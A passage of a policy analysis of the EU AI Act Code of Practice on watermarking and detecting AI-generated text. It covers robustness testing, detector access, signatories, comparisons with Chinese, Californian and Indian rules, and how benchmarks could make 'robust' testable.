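Providers must test their marks against ordinary changes and attacks. For text, ordinary changes include replacing words, inserting or deleting characters, swapping letters for lookalikes from other alphabets, paraphrasing, and translating into another language and back. Attacks include removing a mark or copying one onto other content. Each provider chooses which attacks are plausible enough to test.

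The Code lists the edits that destroy most text watermarks, but it sets no minimum detection rate after those edits and no maximum false positive rate. It requires only "low error rates". It also doesn't specify how heavy a paraphrase should be, so a provider could test its watermark on text with one word in ten changed or on text in which a strong model has rewritten every sentence.

Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers use their own. They may bring in independent experts but don't have to. Authorities can ask for documentation and access to the detector, but the Code doesn't explicitly require providers to publish their test results. In its April comments on the second draft, the human rights group WITNESS (2026) called for stronger public reporting requirements.

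#### Preserving marks

A provider that signs the Code must try to preserve metadata in files that users give its system. Its terms of use must prohibit people from deliberately removing metadata, although the provider of an open-source system only has to mention this as good practice. These two rules don't cover watermarks, so a provider whose chatbot rewrites another model's text doesn't have to preserve the watermark.

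Signatories also can't sell or promote tools whose purpose is to get around machine-readable marks, including watermarks. This ban doesn't apply to companies that haven't signed.

Platforms aren't responsible under Article 50 for content they only pass on. The Commission and the Code's drafters encourage them to keep the marks, but a social network that strips metadata from an uploaded PDF doesn't break this rule.

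#### Checking several providers at once

Someone who wants to know whether AI wrote a text usually doesn't know which provider to ask. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together in some way. Bontcheva and colleagues suggest a standard method for sending a text to the right detectors, a shared detector, or a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use.

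Running more detectors increases the risk of a false positive. If a school checked an unmarked essay with ten independent detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive would be almost 10%.

A signpost would avoid this because the school would need to run only one detector. In free-form text, though, the signpost would have to be invisible characters or another watermark, and editing could remove either.

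### Who signed

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the Code, according to the European Commission. Of these, 103 signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The section for deployers was signed by 219, including news sites, advertising agencies and the National Bank of Romania. Some organisations signed both sections.

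Amazon, Apple, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba weren't on the list. They still have to comply with the Act if they offer generative systems in the EU, and a company that didn't sign doesn't necessarily oppose marking. For example, Massin (2026) names Apple among the companies Google works with on AI transparency in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*.

### The December deadline

The extension for older systems ended on 2 December, but a thorough paraphrase still removes the watermark. Gábor (2026) was therefore too optimistic in telling Hungarian readers at the time, in *Életbe lépett az új uniós szabályozás, vége az AI-jal való trükközéseknek*, that tricks with AI were over. Gábor also asked whether students who use AI should be afraid. The Act doesn't penalise them, but a watermark could get them into trouble if their school bans AI and has access to the detector.

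The same day, Byrne (2026) reported in EUobserver that large technology companies were struggling to let people check whether a text came from their tools. Scott Aaronson, who developed a text watermark at OpenAI, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

Anthropic and OpenAI still limited their text detectors to approved users. The Code permits such restrictions, but they are harder to reconcile with the Commission's guidelines, which state that providers must make detection available to people who may be exposed to the content. That would include someone who receives a suspicious email. The guidelines also state that marking text without a means of detecting the mark doesn't satisfy the Act.

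Security is a fairly weak reason to restrict a detector that answers only yes or no, since in Meta's test such a detector gave attackers little extra help. The risk that people will misread the results is a stronger reason, but restricting access doesn't remove it, because a teacher can misread a result as easily as anyone else.

### What the duty catches and what it misses

The best argument for the duty is that many people have no reason to hide their use of AI. They copy a chatbot's answer into a report or onto a website and leave it mostly unchanged. A watermark in such text can help a search engine identify mass-produced articles, for example. The European Commission also hopes that marks will help large platforms find and label AI-generated disinformation.

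How much AI text the duty makes detectable depends on how much people edit it. If people left 70% of AI texts unchanged, replaced a tenth of the words in 20%, and replaced a quarter of the words in the other 10%, OpenAI's detector would find about 79% of the texts, based on the rates OpenAI published for 400-token passages. If the shares were 30%, 30% and 40%, it would find about 54%. No published study appears to have measured the real shares, so the benefit of the duty is hard to estimate.

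The benefit is probably smallest for short posts. A detector could pool the weak evidence from many posts by the same account, but only if the provider had watermarked them. The Code doesn't require watermarks on text under 200 tokens, so this check would depend on providers marking short posts voluntarily.

Critics also object to how the mark affects honest users. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) compares it to a badge of shame. This concern is reasonable where schools or employers treat any AI assistance as cheating, but the harm depends more on their rules than on the watermark. Another common complaint, that watermarks make AI writing worse, has less support. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that experts reject it.

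The duty is also weak against people who want to deceive, because they can rewrite the text or use a model that adds no mark. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make both easier. A company that offers a chatbot based on one has to mark the chatbot's output, even if the system is open source. An organisation that publishes only the model has no such duty, though the Commission encourages it to build in a mark. WITNESS asked for stronger requirements on open-weight models in April, but the final Code also only encourages model providers to add watermarks.

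Someone with a capable open-weight model can therefore generate unmarked text or use the model to paraphrase marked text from Claude. Text paraphrased by another watermarked chatbot will usually carry that chatbot's mark. As more chatbots comply with the duty, people are less likely to remove every mark by accident, but it has little effect on someone who deliberately chooses an unmarked model.

### Rules in China, California and India

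Of the three best-known comparable sets of rules outside the EU, only China's covers text.

| Rules | Applies from | Covers text? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Yes | Visible labels, plus metadata in files |
| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | No | Hidden marks and a free public detector for images, video and audio |
| India's amended IT rules | 20 February 2026 | No | Labels and, where feasible, metadata for realistic audio and visual content |

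China relies mainly on a visible label for AI-generated text. Readers can understand it without a detector, but users can delete it in seconds. The Chinese measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. A provider may supply text without the visible label if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling the text. The provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

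California requires large providers to offer the public a free detector, but lawmakers left text out of the marking and detection requirements. The law therefore doesn't show that a free public detector for text, which Aaronson finds missing in Europe, is practical.

### Making "robust" testable

The European Commission expects harmonised technical standards to replace the current mix of company methods, but according to the Code, recognised tests for watermarks don't exist yet. The Commission planned to launch two task forces of signatories in September 2026. Bontcheva and colleagues want the task force for providers to support shared benchmarks, and encourage companies to contribute reference datasets and organise exercises in which experts try to defeat the marks. The AI Office can endorse a benchmark after consulting the AI Board and the task force.

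A benchmark first has to fix the false positive rate. Suppose editing leaves a watermark with an average z-score of 3, and scores vary as much as they do for unmarked text. A provider could truthfully report any of these results for the same watermark on the same texts:

| False positive rate | Edited texts detected |
|---|---|
| 5% | 91% |
| 1% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 46% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% |

The benchmark would also have to specify the length and type of text, name the model that does the paraphrasing and set a minimum similarity in meaning. Otherwise, a provider could test its watermark against a weak paraphraser, or a critic could defeat the watermark by changing what the text says. WaterPark, the testing platform built by Liang and colleagues, already runs different watermarks through the same edits and could serve as a starting point.

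Checking a detector's false positive rate requires more texts than many published tests use. If a detector flags none of 300 unmarked texts, an auditor can be 95% confident only that its false positive rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 texts with no false flags. To show this for non-native writers or speakers of a particular dialect, the auditor would need about 3,000 human-written texts from each group. The Code requires providers to test varied content, but it doesn't require separate error rates for groups of writers.

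An audit also has to cover the detector that people use, not just versions built by outside researchers. Market surveillance authorities can demand access to providers' marking and detection systems. They could have each provider's current model write a fixed set of texts, edit all the texts in the same way, and compare detection rates at the same false positive rate. They would have to repeat the test after major updates, because a new model with less freedom in its word choices can weaken a watermark even if the watermarking software hasn't changed.
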